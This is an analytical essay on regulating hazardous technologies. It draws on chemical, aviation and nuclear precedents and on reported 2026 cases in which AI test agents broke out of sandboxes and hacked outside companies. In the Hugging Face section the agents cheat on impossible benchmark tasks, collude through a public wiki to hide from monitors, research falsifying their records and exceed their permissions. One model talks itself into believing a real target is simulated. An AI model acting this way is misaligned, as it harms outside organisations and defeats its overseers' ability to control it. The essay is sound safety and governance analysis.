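The EPA has also delayed a separate rule on chemical spills. Plants near water that hold very large amounts of hazardous substances were supposed to have plans for a worst-case spill by June 2027. In October 2026, the agency moved the deadline to June 2030, according to National Law Review's *EPA Delays Clean Water Act Hazardous Substance Facility Response Plan Requirements* (2026). The requirement remains, but the EPA says it may revise the details before then.

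The Chemical Safety Board may lose its funding. It costs about $14 million a year and has fewer than 50 employees. The White House wants to close it, arguing that it duplicates the work of the EPA and OSHA. That argument is weak, because those agencies mostly look for violations and the board was created to look for causes beyond them.

In May 2026, a tank rupture at a packaging plant in Longview, Washington, killed 11 people. While the US Chemical Safety Board was beginning its investigation, a House committee was considering cutting the board's budget to about $8.2 million, according to Chemical Processing's *Congress Considers Drastic Budget Cuts to Chemical Safety Board*. The committee instead approved $14 million for 2027, but both chambers and the president still had to approve the money, according to KIRO 7's *Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board at risk of losing funding*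 (2026).

In May 2025, an executive order directed the NRC to rewrite its regulations within 18 months and to decide on each application for a new reactor within 18 months. If the old process mostly wasted time, this could speed up construction with little loss of safety. But *Uranium Triangle* found that longer reviews were linked to fewer later safety problems, which is a reason for caution about a fixed deadline.

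*Profits Over Safety*, published by the left-wing news site Common Dreams, links the Longview disaster and a chemical emergency in California the same month to the administration's deregulation. The timing does not support blaming the EPA's proposed repeal of the 2024 rule, because plants would not have had to meet most of the rule's requirements until May 2027 anyway. Fewer inspections could have a faster effect, but two accidents are not enough evidence that they did.

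It will take years to see the effects of these changes. Serious chemical accidents are rare enough that the national count can rise or fall by chance, and reactors approved under the new licensing process will need a long operating record before their safety can be judged. For chemical plants, comparing states may eventually be more informative than the national count, because California and New Jersey have stricter accident-prevention rules of their own. If the federal changes matter, accidents should become more common elsewhere relative to those two states.

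## Whether AI can be made safe by learning from accidents

The chemical rules that followed Bhopal and the industry body that followed Three Mile Island both came from studying an accident. Aviation has taken this method furthest. Higgins, in *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*, counts more than 89,000 aircraft accidents since the first years of powered flight. For example, manufacturers installed landing gear warning systems only after a number of planes had landed with their wheels up because pilots forgot to lower them.

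American airlines now try to find hazards before they cause a crash. Since 1997, a group of companies, unions and government agencies has looked for warning signs in data from ordinary flights and in anonymous reports from staff. Its members agreed early on not to compete on safety and to share what they learned.

Learning from accidents works when people survive them, notice them and can find the cause, and when the next accident is likely to resemble the last. Landing-gear accidents met all these conditions and everyday AI failures meet some, but an AI catastrophe might meet none.

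### Accidents small enough to learn from

An airliner crash kills at most a few hundred people and leaves the rest of the fleet intact. Most AI malfunctions so far have done far less harm, so developers get plenty of practice at fixing them. Wildavsky's case for trial and error applies well to these failures.

A fault in a widely used model could cause the same failure in many places before anyone has studied the first. Switching suppliers may not help, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that separately developed models seem to process information in similar ways and may share weaknesses. However, a developer can replace a model on its own servers for every customer at once, whereas an airline has to modify its planes one by one. A sudden replacement can still disrupt customers' work, and nobody can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

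If people lose control of an advanced AI, they might not get a second attempt. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky compares building superintelligence to launching a space probe. One probe flew for 330 days, then lost contact three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that a valve leaked fuel and oxidizer vapors, which exploded when the engine restarted. Engineers could not retrieve the probe to fix it, and because they build each probe for a new mission, the next one can fail in new ways.

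Critics reply that developers can experiment on weaker AI systems and learn from their failures. This works only if the dangerous faults also appear in weaker systems. The experiment with the coin-collecting agent is mild evidence that some do, since a harmless system learned the wrong goal, which would be alarming in a powerful one. But the experiment is not evidence about faults that appear only once a system can deceive its testers.

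### Noticing the failure

An AI failure can be harder to notice than a crash because the system may appear to be working well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard tests as models without this training. Models also increasingly recognize when someone is testing them and may then behave differently.

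Harm can also begin before a model is released. Leading companies have more capable models internally than the ones they sell, so public incidents mostly reveal the faults of weaker systems. Outsiders might learn about an accident during training only if the company told them.

In principle, AI developers could collect better data than airlines do, because they can record every action an agent takes. They could also learn without waiting for an accident. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) suggests introducing faults into realistic work to see whether the organization detects and contains them.

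But collecting data does not guarantee that anyone learns from it. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, studied American airlines from 1990 to 2007. The airlines improved after accidents, including those of other airlines, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses without clear warning signs. Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* gives the example of a Southwest Airlines flight in 2000. Its pilots landed at Burbank, California, with a steep, fast approach that had worked before, but this time the plane crashed through a metal fence and stopped near a gas station. If airlines failed to learn from some near misses despite decades of practice and a strict regulator, AI developers will probably fail to learn from some too.

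Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect people to get used to warnings from AI. They argue in "Will there be warning shots?", from *If Anyone Builds It*, that each slightly more competent escape attempt will seem like old news. The White House Accord is a partial counterexample. It followed developers' disclosures about unauthorized access by their models, but it carries no penalties.

### Finding the cause

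AI researchers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer, whereas investigators can take apart a landing gear and explain why it failed. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes current models as "grown" from data and computing power, without a blueprint of their internal logic. In *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine people going back in time by a week after superintelligence kills everyone. They think experts still would not know what the AI had been thinking.

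In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue that AI is not too novel for ordinary safety methods. They argue that before disasters such as Bhopal and the *Challenger* explosion, people knew about the hazards but did not act on them. Their AI example is a model that used past healthcare costs to judge how sick patients were and help decide who should get extra care. Because Black patients had lower costs for the same conditions, the model underestimated their needs. Researchers could explain this error without understanding the model's internal calculations. Kroll and colleagues also warn against looking for a single root cause, since a system can fail even when every part works as intended.

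This is a convincing argument that AI companies can learn from other industries about rushed work, ignored warnings and bad incentives. Those lessons are less helpful against a hazard that nobody has recognized. Kroll and colleagues also decline to consider hypothetical future systems.

Unlike crash investigators, people investigating AI accidents can run the same model on the same input thousands of times and find out what triggers a failure, even if they cannot explain it. But first they need to know that AI was involved. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a paper based on a workshop with 22 experts, reports that it is often hard to tell how much AI and people each contributed to an incident. For instance, databases of software vulnerabilities typically do not record whether AI played a part.

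### Whether the next failure will resemble the last

Airlines fly the same types of aircraft for decades, so a safety fix stays useful for a long time. But the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month. By the time investigators understand a failure, the developer may have replaced the model, and a legislature may need several more years to pass a law.

Some safety lessons should last, because developers build successive models with similar methods. But if the lessons go out of date as capabilities grow, safety knowledge is worth less than Gan supposes.

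It is also hard to tell whether one model is safer than another. Aviation safety can be measured in deaths per departure, and nuclear regulators estimate the chance of damage to a reactor's core, but AI has no equivalent measure. Touzet and colleagues point out that scores on capability tests measure a source of risk, not how likely harm is or how bad it would be. The EU's code of practice asks developers to use "state of the art" methods of modeling risk, but Jackson and colleagues find no agreement on what those are.

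There is also no agreement on how much risk is acceptable. Özcan finds in *Establishing AI risk thresholds* that government agencies commonly set the limit in nuclear power, aviation, food and medicine, while AI companies mainly govern themselves. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) notes that nobody has published an authoritative, universally accepted set of limits for severe AI risks.

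### What a quiet record can prove

Suppose that the yearly probability of a catastrophe is p and stays the same. The chance of getting through n years without one is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the yearly probability of a catastrophe were 26 percent, the chance of ten years without one would be 0.74¹⁰, or about 5 percent. By the usual 95 percent standard, ten years without a catastrophe therefore rule out only yearly probabilities above about 26 percent. The true probability may be far lower, but the record alone cannot exclude one that high.

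| Years without a catastrophe | Highest yearly probability not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

The first row covers roughly the time since President Trump rescinded the Biden order. Even a long record would be misleading about the risk of an accident that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to record it.

It is even harder to distinguish a 1 percent yearly risk from a 2 percent one. Over a lifetime of 80 years, the chance of no catastrophe is about 45 percent at the lower risk and 20 percent at the higher one. Someone who initially thought the two risks equally likely would, after 80 years without a catastrophe, be only 69 percent confident that the risk was 1 percent. They would learn almost nothing from exactly one catastrophe in that time, since its probability is 36 percent at the lower risk and 32 percent at the higher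 one.

Suppose one system of regulation carries a 1 percent risk of catastrophe each year and another carries a 2 percent risk. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance, researchers would need to observe each system for about 2,300 years. They would expect around 23 catastrophes under the first and 46 under the second. Comparing many countries at once would not solve the problem, because a catastrophe in one could affect them all.

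A decade without a catastrophe cannot show that light regulation is safe or, if the rules were strict, that they worked. A catastrophe alone would not settle the question either, but an investigation might find that a particular missing rule would have prevented it. That finding would be much better evidence than the number of catastrophes.

### Why billions of uses do not solve the problem

Developers may not be able to gather enough evidence of safety quickly, even though people use AI far more often than they fly. Self-driving cars show how much evidence they might need. To show with 95 percent confidence that a car causes no more than one death per 100 million miles, a company would have to drive it about 300 million miles without a death. Showing that it is modestly safer than a human driver would take far more. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* that demonstrating reliability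 could take hundreds of millions and sometimes hundreds of billions of miles, and concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence before cars went on sale.

These calculations treat each mile as an independent trial. Software often violates this assumption because a fault may stay hidden through a huge number of similar uses and then appear whenever conditions change. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) examines a safety system for a nuclear plant and finds that assuming independent tests can make reliability estimates extremely optimistic. A billion harmless conversations with a chatbot are likewise weak evidence of how the same model would behave if it controlled a power grid.

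The risk from AI is also unlikely to stay constant, as Gan's hazard equation implies. Suppose the yearly risk starts at 0.5 percent and doubles every year. The chance of five years without a catastrophic accident is about 85 percent, but the risk in the sixth year is 16 percent. Anyone who judged the sixth year's risk by the first five years would badly underestimate it.

### Learning from the steps before a disaster

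Nuclear engineers also had few disasters to study, so they broke a meltdown into smaller events that they could observe or estimate. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study was the first large attempt to do this.

Suppose a pipe breaks once in ten years, and the main and backup cooling each then fail one time in a hundred. If the failures are independent, the chance of all three is one in 100,000 a year. Nobody could measure that directly, but engineers can study each step. If whatever disables the main cooling also disables the backup half the time, the chance rises to one in 2,000. Fukushima had this weakness, and one tsunami flooded most of its backup generators.

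AI researchers could apply the same approach to loss of control by estimating how often a model tries to exceed its permissions, how often monitoring misses the attempt and how often other safeguards fail to stop it. A regulator could compare these rates under different rules without waiting for a catastrophe. This is the most promising way to learn how a regime affects risk, but the estimates would be unreliable if the safeguards shared a weakness. For example, a model that can fool its safety tests might also fool the system that monitors it. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) recommends several layers of protection because no single technique is dependable enough, and examines whether the layers would fail together. Jackson and colleagues report that most current models of AI risk assume that their inputs are independent, which is rarely justified.

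Engineers can list most of the ways a reactor or aircraft might fail, but a general-purpose AI system can fail in ways that nobody has thought to list. If an estimate of the total risk leaves out one path to disaster, it will be too low, however carefully researchers measure the others.

### Which lessons scholars take from nuclear power

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to make recommendations about AI. The works on domestic safety regulation are fairly optimistic. They recommend managing risks before harm occurs, giving an outside body the expertise to oversee developers, settling liability in advance, and investigating incidents and near misses. Some also recommend adopting the nuclear principle that a company must show its risks are below a set limit before it proceeds.

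Scholars are more doubtful about copying the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites around the world. Inspectors can track uranium much more easily than software, and AI changes faster than international institutions do. Some proposals would track advanced chips instead. But chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and once someone releases a trained model, others can copy it without repeating the training, which has no direct parallel in nuclear technology.

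Hatz argues that comparing AI with nuclear technology can be useful even where the two differ, because it can show that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. That is reasonable, but the review included only works that drew recommendations from the nuclear case, so it probably overrepresents scholars who find the comparison helpful. Several of those scholars acknowledge that nuclear history happened only once, so no one can observe how it would have gone under different rules.

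Touzet and colleagues studied five industries, including nuclear power, aviation and finance. All five combine estimates of probability with firm guarantees against certain unacceptable events. AI developers cannot yet give such guarantees, because nobody can verify from a model's design that it will never do a particular thing. Until they can, adopting another industry's methods for estimating risk will not provide the same protection.

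## What AI developers have done under light regulation

Smaller accidents give some evidence of how AI developers behave when they face few rules. The best-documented accident happened in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks earlier. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed break-ins by their own models. Developers have also held back models, published embarrassing findings and delayed their work when no law required it.

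### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The company was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it had trained to be highly persistent and never planned to release. To measure the models' full ability, it had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from hacking. The agents were supposed to work without internet access or contact with one another.

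The test's makers had unintentionally included some impossible tasks. An outside review, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, many about ways to cheat. Within hours they worked out how to produce the right answers. But they expected the scoring program to check how they got those answers, and about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never added such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking Hugging Face.

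The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign of tampering with public models or datasets. The harm was far below any threshold for a catastrophe, but the incident was still a mild case of loss of control, since the agents acted for days with no one directing them before OpenAI stopped them.

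The technical report that OpenAI published in August gives the sequence of events.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12–13 | During training, agents begin leaving messages for one another on an internal software service |
| May 26 | Agents reach the internet through the same service; an OpenAI team notices unauthorized access around this time |
| June 27 | An alert leads responders to the message board; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
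| July 5 | After the service crashes, responders find that agents have taken control of it |
| July 7 | Tests resume after repairs |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing who is responsible |
| July 19–20 | Another alert leads OpenAI to its own models; it stops the test and tells Hugging Face |
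| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public |

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in at Hugging Face to connect it to OpenAI's own models. By then, Hugging Face had announced the attack and reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI had also contacted Hugging Face on July 17, as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe.

The decision on June 27 looks worse than the slow detection because responders already knew that agents were using an internal service in a way nobody had intended. OpenAI acknowledges that it could have responded sooner to some early signals. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) cites an OpenAI employee who said the company carefully monitored agents on its internal coding platform but ran tests on a separate system that it did not monitor by default.

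Experts disagree about how careless this was. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, calling the test "totally normal". Stephen Casper of Harvard thought OpenAI had neither isolated nor monitored the agents particularly well. Both could be right, because precautions that were adequate for weaker models may have stayed in place as the models became better at hacking.

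### What the law required OpenAI to disclose

California's SB 53, the only American frontier AI law then in force, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. Most of the triggers that the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) describes require a death or bodily injury, but the enacted law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The agents' research into falsifying their own records comes close to meeting this trigger, but a company could argue that the risk was not catastrophic.

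Booth reports that OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose the break-in, and that no law governed the security of AI systems used internally. New York's legislature had passed a version of the RAISE Act that, according to its sponsor, Alex Bores, would have required disclosure. Bores blames lobbying by OpenAI and others for the weaker final law.

European law probably had a gap too, because the AI Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market, as CEP's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* points out. OpenAI never put the research model on the market, but it was already releasing GPT-5.6 Sol to customers, so the exemption is a weaker defense for that model. Both OpenAI and Anthropic told the European Commission about their incidents before telling the public, according to The Financial Express.

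OpenAI was less open about another case. For about two months, its agents used a mostly abandoned German programming wiki as a message board, where they shared advice on cheating and hiding from human monitors. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that independent researchers counted more than 15,000 edits by the agents. When the wiki's moderators began deleting pages in June, one agent directed the others to a backup page.

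OpenAI confirmed the German wiki case in September, only after Reuters had reported it. Some employees had known about it for weeks. Two members of Congress had already asked the company whether it knew of incidents like the one at Hugging Face, and it had refused to answer. OpenAI later said that the wiki activity was not a security incident and resembled behavior it had already reported. The company filed a report with the European Commission, but the Commission would not tell reporters when it had received it, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

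On September 16, OpenAI published a voluntary policy, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, and six more cases, the earliest from October 2025. NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* notes that OpenAI had acknowledged some incidents, including the intrusion into RubyGems, only after outsiders reported them.

OpenAI's record on disclosure is therefore mixed. It announced its role in the Hugging Face break-in within about a day of discovering it, but Hugging Face was already investigating and had found evidence pointing to OpenAI. OpenAI did not disclose the wiki case, which is a better test of voluntary disclosure because the company could reasonably expect that nobody would find out.

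### The break-ins at Anthropic and Meta

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations. The earliest break-ins happened in April, about three months before Anthropic noticed them. The two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins either.

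The models had internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment, not because they had escaped. Anthropic had told them that they were in a simulation without internet access.

Three different models were involved, and they responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognized that it was inside a real company's systems and continued. It reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
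- Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package on a public site. It noted that this would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. The package ran on 15 real systems in about an hour.
- An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Anthropic finds the newest model's behavior somewhat encouraging but warns that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. The warning is justified because OpenAI's research model was also new and very capable, yet METR found that the model's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face even though they recognized that it was outside their task.

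In early August, Meta confirmed that one of its models, reportedly Muse Spark 1.1, had broken into another company during a test. Meta blamed a mistake by its contractor Irregular, which replied that this was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed (The Star, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). The two cases look like one contractor's fault that affected two customers, neither of which checked for it, so they are not independent evidence that developers are careless.

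Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Even at that rate, which would be excellent for many products, a developer that runs this many tests can harm several outsiders. The rate could also rise quickly if a new model were better at escaping its test environment or more inclined to try.

### Whether the lapses became routine

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue that organizations can drift toward disaster without anyone acting in bad faith. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalization of deviance in a study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986. Engineers had found erosion in the booster rockets' seals after earlier flights. Each safe return made the erosion seem more acceptable, until people who wanted to delay a launch had to prove that launching was unsafe.

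Barkett and colleagues name four causes of this drift: pressure to produce, false confidence from past success, organizational structures that keep information from the people who need it, and outside oversight that loses its independence. They believe all four are present at frontier AI developers.

The OpenAI case fits the second cause well. Agents had reached the internet in May without known serious harm, and in June the on-call staff let the test continue. The employee who spoke to Booth said that related incidents had been "happening for a while" inside the company and that models had broken out of test environments before. The case also fits the third cause. One team saw the agents' messages in May, but OpenAI admits in its report that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting incidents still did not understand the messages' significance.

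There is less evidence of pressure to produce. Tests resumed two days after OpenAI found that agents had taken control of an internal service, which seems hasty in hindsight. But there is no public record of anyone asking for a longer pause and being overruled, as the *Challenger* engineers were when they asked to delay the launch.

The fourth cause fits poorly because there was little government oversight of internal testing to erode. The closest substitute was METR's review, which OpenAI invited after the accident. OpenAI chose the dates the review covered and could redact non-public information. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. It acknowledges that it made some editorial decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, but it stands by its conclusions.

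OpenAI removed shared passwords and blocked the weaknesses it had found, but the agents then found another one. The company seems to have treated a warning as a technical fault to repair, without asking why the agents kept trying to get out. This was a less serious failure than ignoring the warning, but it had much the same result.

The theory does not explain what happened at Anthropic. Staff there had failed to look for break-ins, so they did not know about them and had not become used to them. They stopped all hacking tests on the day they found the first signs. Barkett and colleagues also rely on three famous disasters, which they accept cannot show how often drift ends in failure.

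Barkett and colleagues argue that organizations can follow every procedure and still drift into unsafe practices. If so, a new law that adds procedures may not be enough. They recommend safety teams that commercial managers cannot overrule, and outside investigators who do not depend on a developer for access.

### Company safety frameworks

Frontier developers publish frameworks that describe which dangers they test for and what they will do if a model becomes too dangerous. New laws have encouraged this. In May 2026, OpenAI published a *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices meet California's and Europe's requirements (OpenAI, 2026). Its older *Preparedness Framework* remains the basis of its approach.

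Since April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has allowed the company to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, judge that relaxing the safeguards would not meaningfully add to the danger, and announce the decision. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

This clause makes some sense for misuse, because restricting one model may achieve little if criminals can already get help from another. It makes much less sense for accidents, because a rival's unsafe system does not make OpenAI's own system less likely to escape control, and a second poorly controlled model adds another way for an accident to happen.

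The *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approach dangerous limits. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The companies also published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but these sometimes lack numerical limits, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who can stop a project. At OpenAI, executives can overrule the internal safety advisory group.

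Disclosure laws may have led companies to publish longer documents while competition led them to weaken the most demanding promises in those documents. California's law can hold a company to its published framework, but the company can still rewrite a promise before having to keep it.

Seven outside experts graded nine companies for the index.

| Company | Overall grade | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
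|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

"Existential safety" covers plans and research for keeping very advanced AI under control. The grades in that column are low partly because no one knows much about how to do this, so they do not show that the companies refused to adopt a known solution.

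The index measures policies and published practices, not the likelihood of accidents. Its evidence ends on June 3, before the summer's disclosures. OpenAI led the section on risk assessment because of its broad testing, but OpenAI's worst known accident happened during a test a month later. A company can measure a model's dangerous abilities well and still fail to contain the model during the tests.

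### Restraint that no law required

In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to offer its Mythos model to the general public. The model had found thousands of previously unknown weaknesses in widely used software. No law required Anthropic to hold the model back, and a public release would probably have been very profitable. In June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version with more safeguards.

This restraint probably gave software companies time to repair their products, but it did less to prevent accidents inside the company. Booth reports that an internal copy of Mythos gained unauthorized access, and that Anthropic learned of it when the model emailed a researcher who was having lunch in a park.

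The summer's disclosures also offer some support for light regulation. OpenAI announced its accident on July 21. Anthropic started its search on July 23, published its findings a week later, and urged other developers to do the same. Its victims had not noticed anything, so it could probably have kept quiet. By early August, three developers had publicly acknowledged break-ins. No regulator ordered this response, and few could have organized it so quickly.

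*OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (Buie-Moltz, 2026) quotes Timothy Laseter, a business professor who worries that punitive rules would end such openness. Companies might hide a weakness if they expected a report to trigger a penalty or a shutdown. This is a sensible warning about how to write rules, but the wiki case suggests that silence can have other causes, since American law threatened no penalties there.

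OpenAI also accepted some disruption to its research. By July 25 it had stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. Its first public statement, OpenAI (2026), described new controls on its research systems that would slow its work.

Customers may add to the pressure on developers. *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes the technology analyst Patrick Moorhead, who predicted that developers would lose business because of the incidents and said that security was becoming more important to companies choosing a supplier. Evidence that customers had actually left would be more convincing than this prediction.

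By September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed a framework for slowing AI development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI had supported it. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg favored continued speed. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that Kai Chen, OpenAI's new head of alignment research, did not believe the industry had made enough progress on alignment and monitoring to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed".

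Anthropic then unilaterally delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, and said that no incident had prompted it. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse.

The delay is a counterexample to the claim that no developer will slow down unless its rivals do. Gan's model predicts that a voluntary pledge on speed would collapse, but this pledge has not yet lasted long enough to test that. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, partly because smaller-scale research continues. The company may also have wanted to influence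 lawmakers or avoid another order like the one that shut down Fable 5, so it might have behaved differently if regulation had seemed unlikely.

### No strict regime to compare with

The break-ins are strong evidence that leading developers ran hazardous systems without adequate containment, and that one of them continued after clear warnings. It is much harder to tell how much light regulation contributed, because that would require comparing them with similar developers under strict rules for internal testing, and no regime in the United States, Europe or China provides such a comparison.

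Mistral, the leading European developer, came last in the index, with no published safety framework, even though Europe has the stricter law. This is a reason not to assume that a law changes conduct as soon as it exists. But the AI Act also binds the American companies at the top of the index, and the Commission could not enforce it against any of them until two months after the index stopped collecting evidence. The ranking therefore compares companies with different home countries, and provides little evidence of what strict enforcement would achieve.

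Counting incidents would be misleading too. A developer that rarely tests its models for hacking has fewer chances to have this kind of accident, and a developer that never searches its records will not discover one. Anthropic and OpenAI have the highest grades in the index and some of the most detailed public accounts of break-ins. Regulators who treated a low number of reports as proof of safety would reward companies for not testing their models or searching their records.

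Whether regulation would have changed what happened depends on the particular rule. Requiring a licence to release a model would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible. Requiring developers to confirm that a test environment is sealed might have caught Irregular's mistake. A rule that developers must stop a test when agents reach the internet without permission, and find out why before resuming, would have applied to OpenAI in May, six weeks before the attack.

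A duty to stop might force developers to interrupt their work frequently, including safety research, if agents leave their test environments as often as OpenAI's employee implied. Developers might also define a breach narrowly to avoid stopping. But OpenAI had to shut down the test, the model and part of its research system anyway, after the agents had harmed another company.

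## Licences, tests, safety cases and audits before release

Requiring companies to stop a test when agents get out is one way to act before anyone gets hurt. Governments have used broader measures in other industries. They can require a licence, a test, a written safety argument or an outside audit before a company proceeds, and they can limit how fast it proceeds. For AI, any of these could apply before a company trains a model, when it starts using the model internally, or when it releases it. By the time of release, training and internal use have already created some of the danger.

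### Licensing

A licensing law forbids a company from starting an activity until an official has checked its evidence against set criteria and given permission. This lowers risk mainly by controlling which systems come into use. It also moves the burden of proof, because the company has to show that its product is safe, whereas without licensing the government has to show that the product is dangerous before it can act. If nobody has good evidence either way, the company does not get a licence.

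The best-known success of drug licensing is that American officials did not approve thalidomide, a sedative first sold in West Germany in 1957 that caused birth defects in roughly 10,000 children worldwide. When a company applied to sell it in the United States in 1960, Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration kept asking for better safety data. She did not know about the birth defects, but her requests delayed approval until the harm came to light in Europe. The same caution also made American patients wait years longer than British ones for beta-blockers, a valuable class of heart drugs.

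Frances Kelsey's delay of the thalidomide application at the FDA protected Americans because the drug's harms emerged in countries that were already selling it. A licensing office for frontier AI could not count on such a warning, since American companies usually release the most advanced models and a catastrophe that began abroad could spread. Nuclear licensing is a closer comparison, and reactors that went through longer reviews later had fewer safety events.

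China already requires approval before a public launch, and the US government came close to a licensing system when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026. The main objection to licensing is that officials can abuse the power or use it unpredictably. The Atlantic Council points out that export controls normally restrict a defined use, such as developing a weapon, while the June order cut off a whole class of users from a product already on sale. It wants Congress to write the process into law because a later president can easily undo executive measures.

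Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposed one such law that month. An agency could block further releases or restrict existing models, but only after specific violations, such as a missing risk report, a failure to give an evaluator enough access, or a finding that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards. The agency could not act on its own opinion of the risk, and lawmakers could also require it to go to court first. This would prevent most arbitrary shutdowns, but the agency could not act if the evaluator missed the danger, and none of the listed remedies would stop a training run.

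### Mandatory testing

A testing rule requires a developer to give testers access to a model so they can try to bring out dangerous abilities and defeat its safeguards. The results can lead the developer to fix faults before customers encounter them. They can also correct a company's mistaken belief that its model is harmless, and in some models of the race between AI developers, that correction is enough to slow the race.

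The strength of a testing rule depends on what happens after a bad result. Under a federal law that OpenAI proposed in June 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would have to evaluate the most capable models before public release. CAISI, a Commerce Department body, now tests models by agreement with developers. Under the proposal, it could recommend changes but not block a release, and if it missed a legal deadline, the company could release the model without penalty.

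Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique from the Institute for Security and Technology, observes that this rule would be weakest when CAISI was busiest. Khan suggests a limited extension when the agency runs late, instead of automatic permission. Denying officials a veto avoids creating a single government censor, and publishing the test results may be enough pressure for ordinary faults. But the arrangement is weak for catastrophes, because neither disclosure nor a later lawsuit can undo one.

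Finding staff to test models is a bigger obstacle than finding money. A draft House bill implies about $100 million a year for CAISI, and running tests costs far less than training a model. But the people who know how to test frontier models mostly work for the companies that build them, at salaries the government cannot match. Khan warns that hiring them makes a revolving door between the agency and those companies hard to avoid, so the agency would need rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

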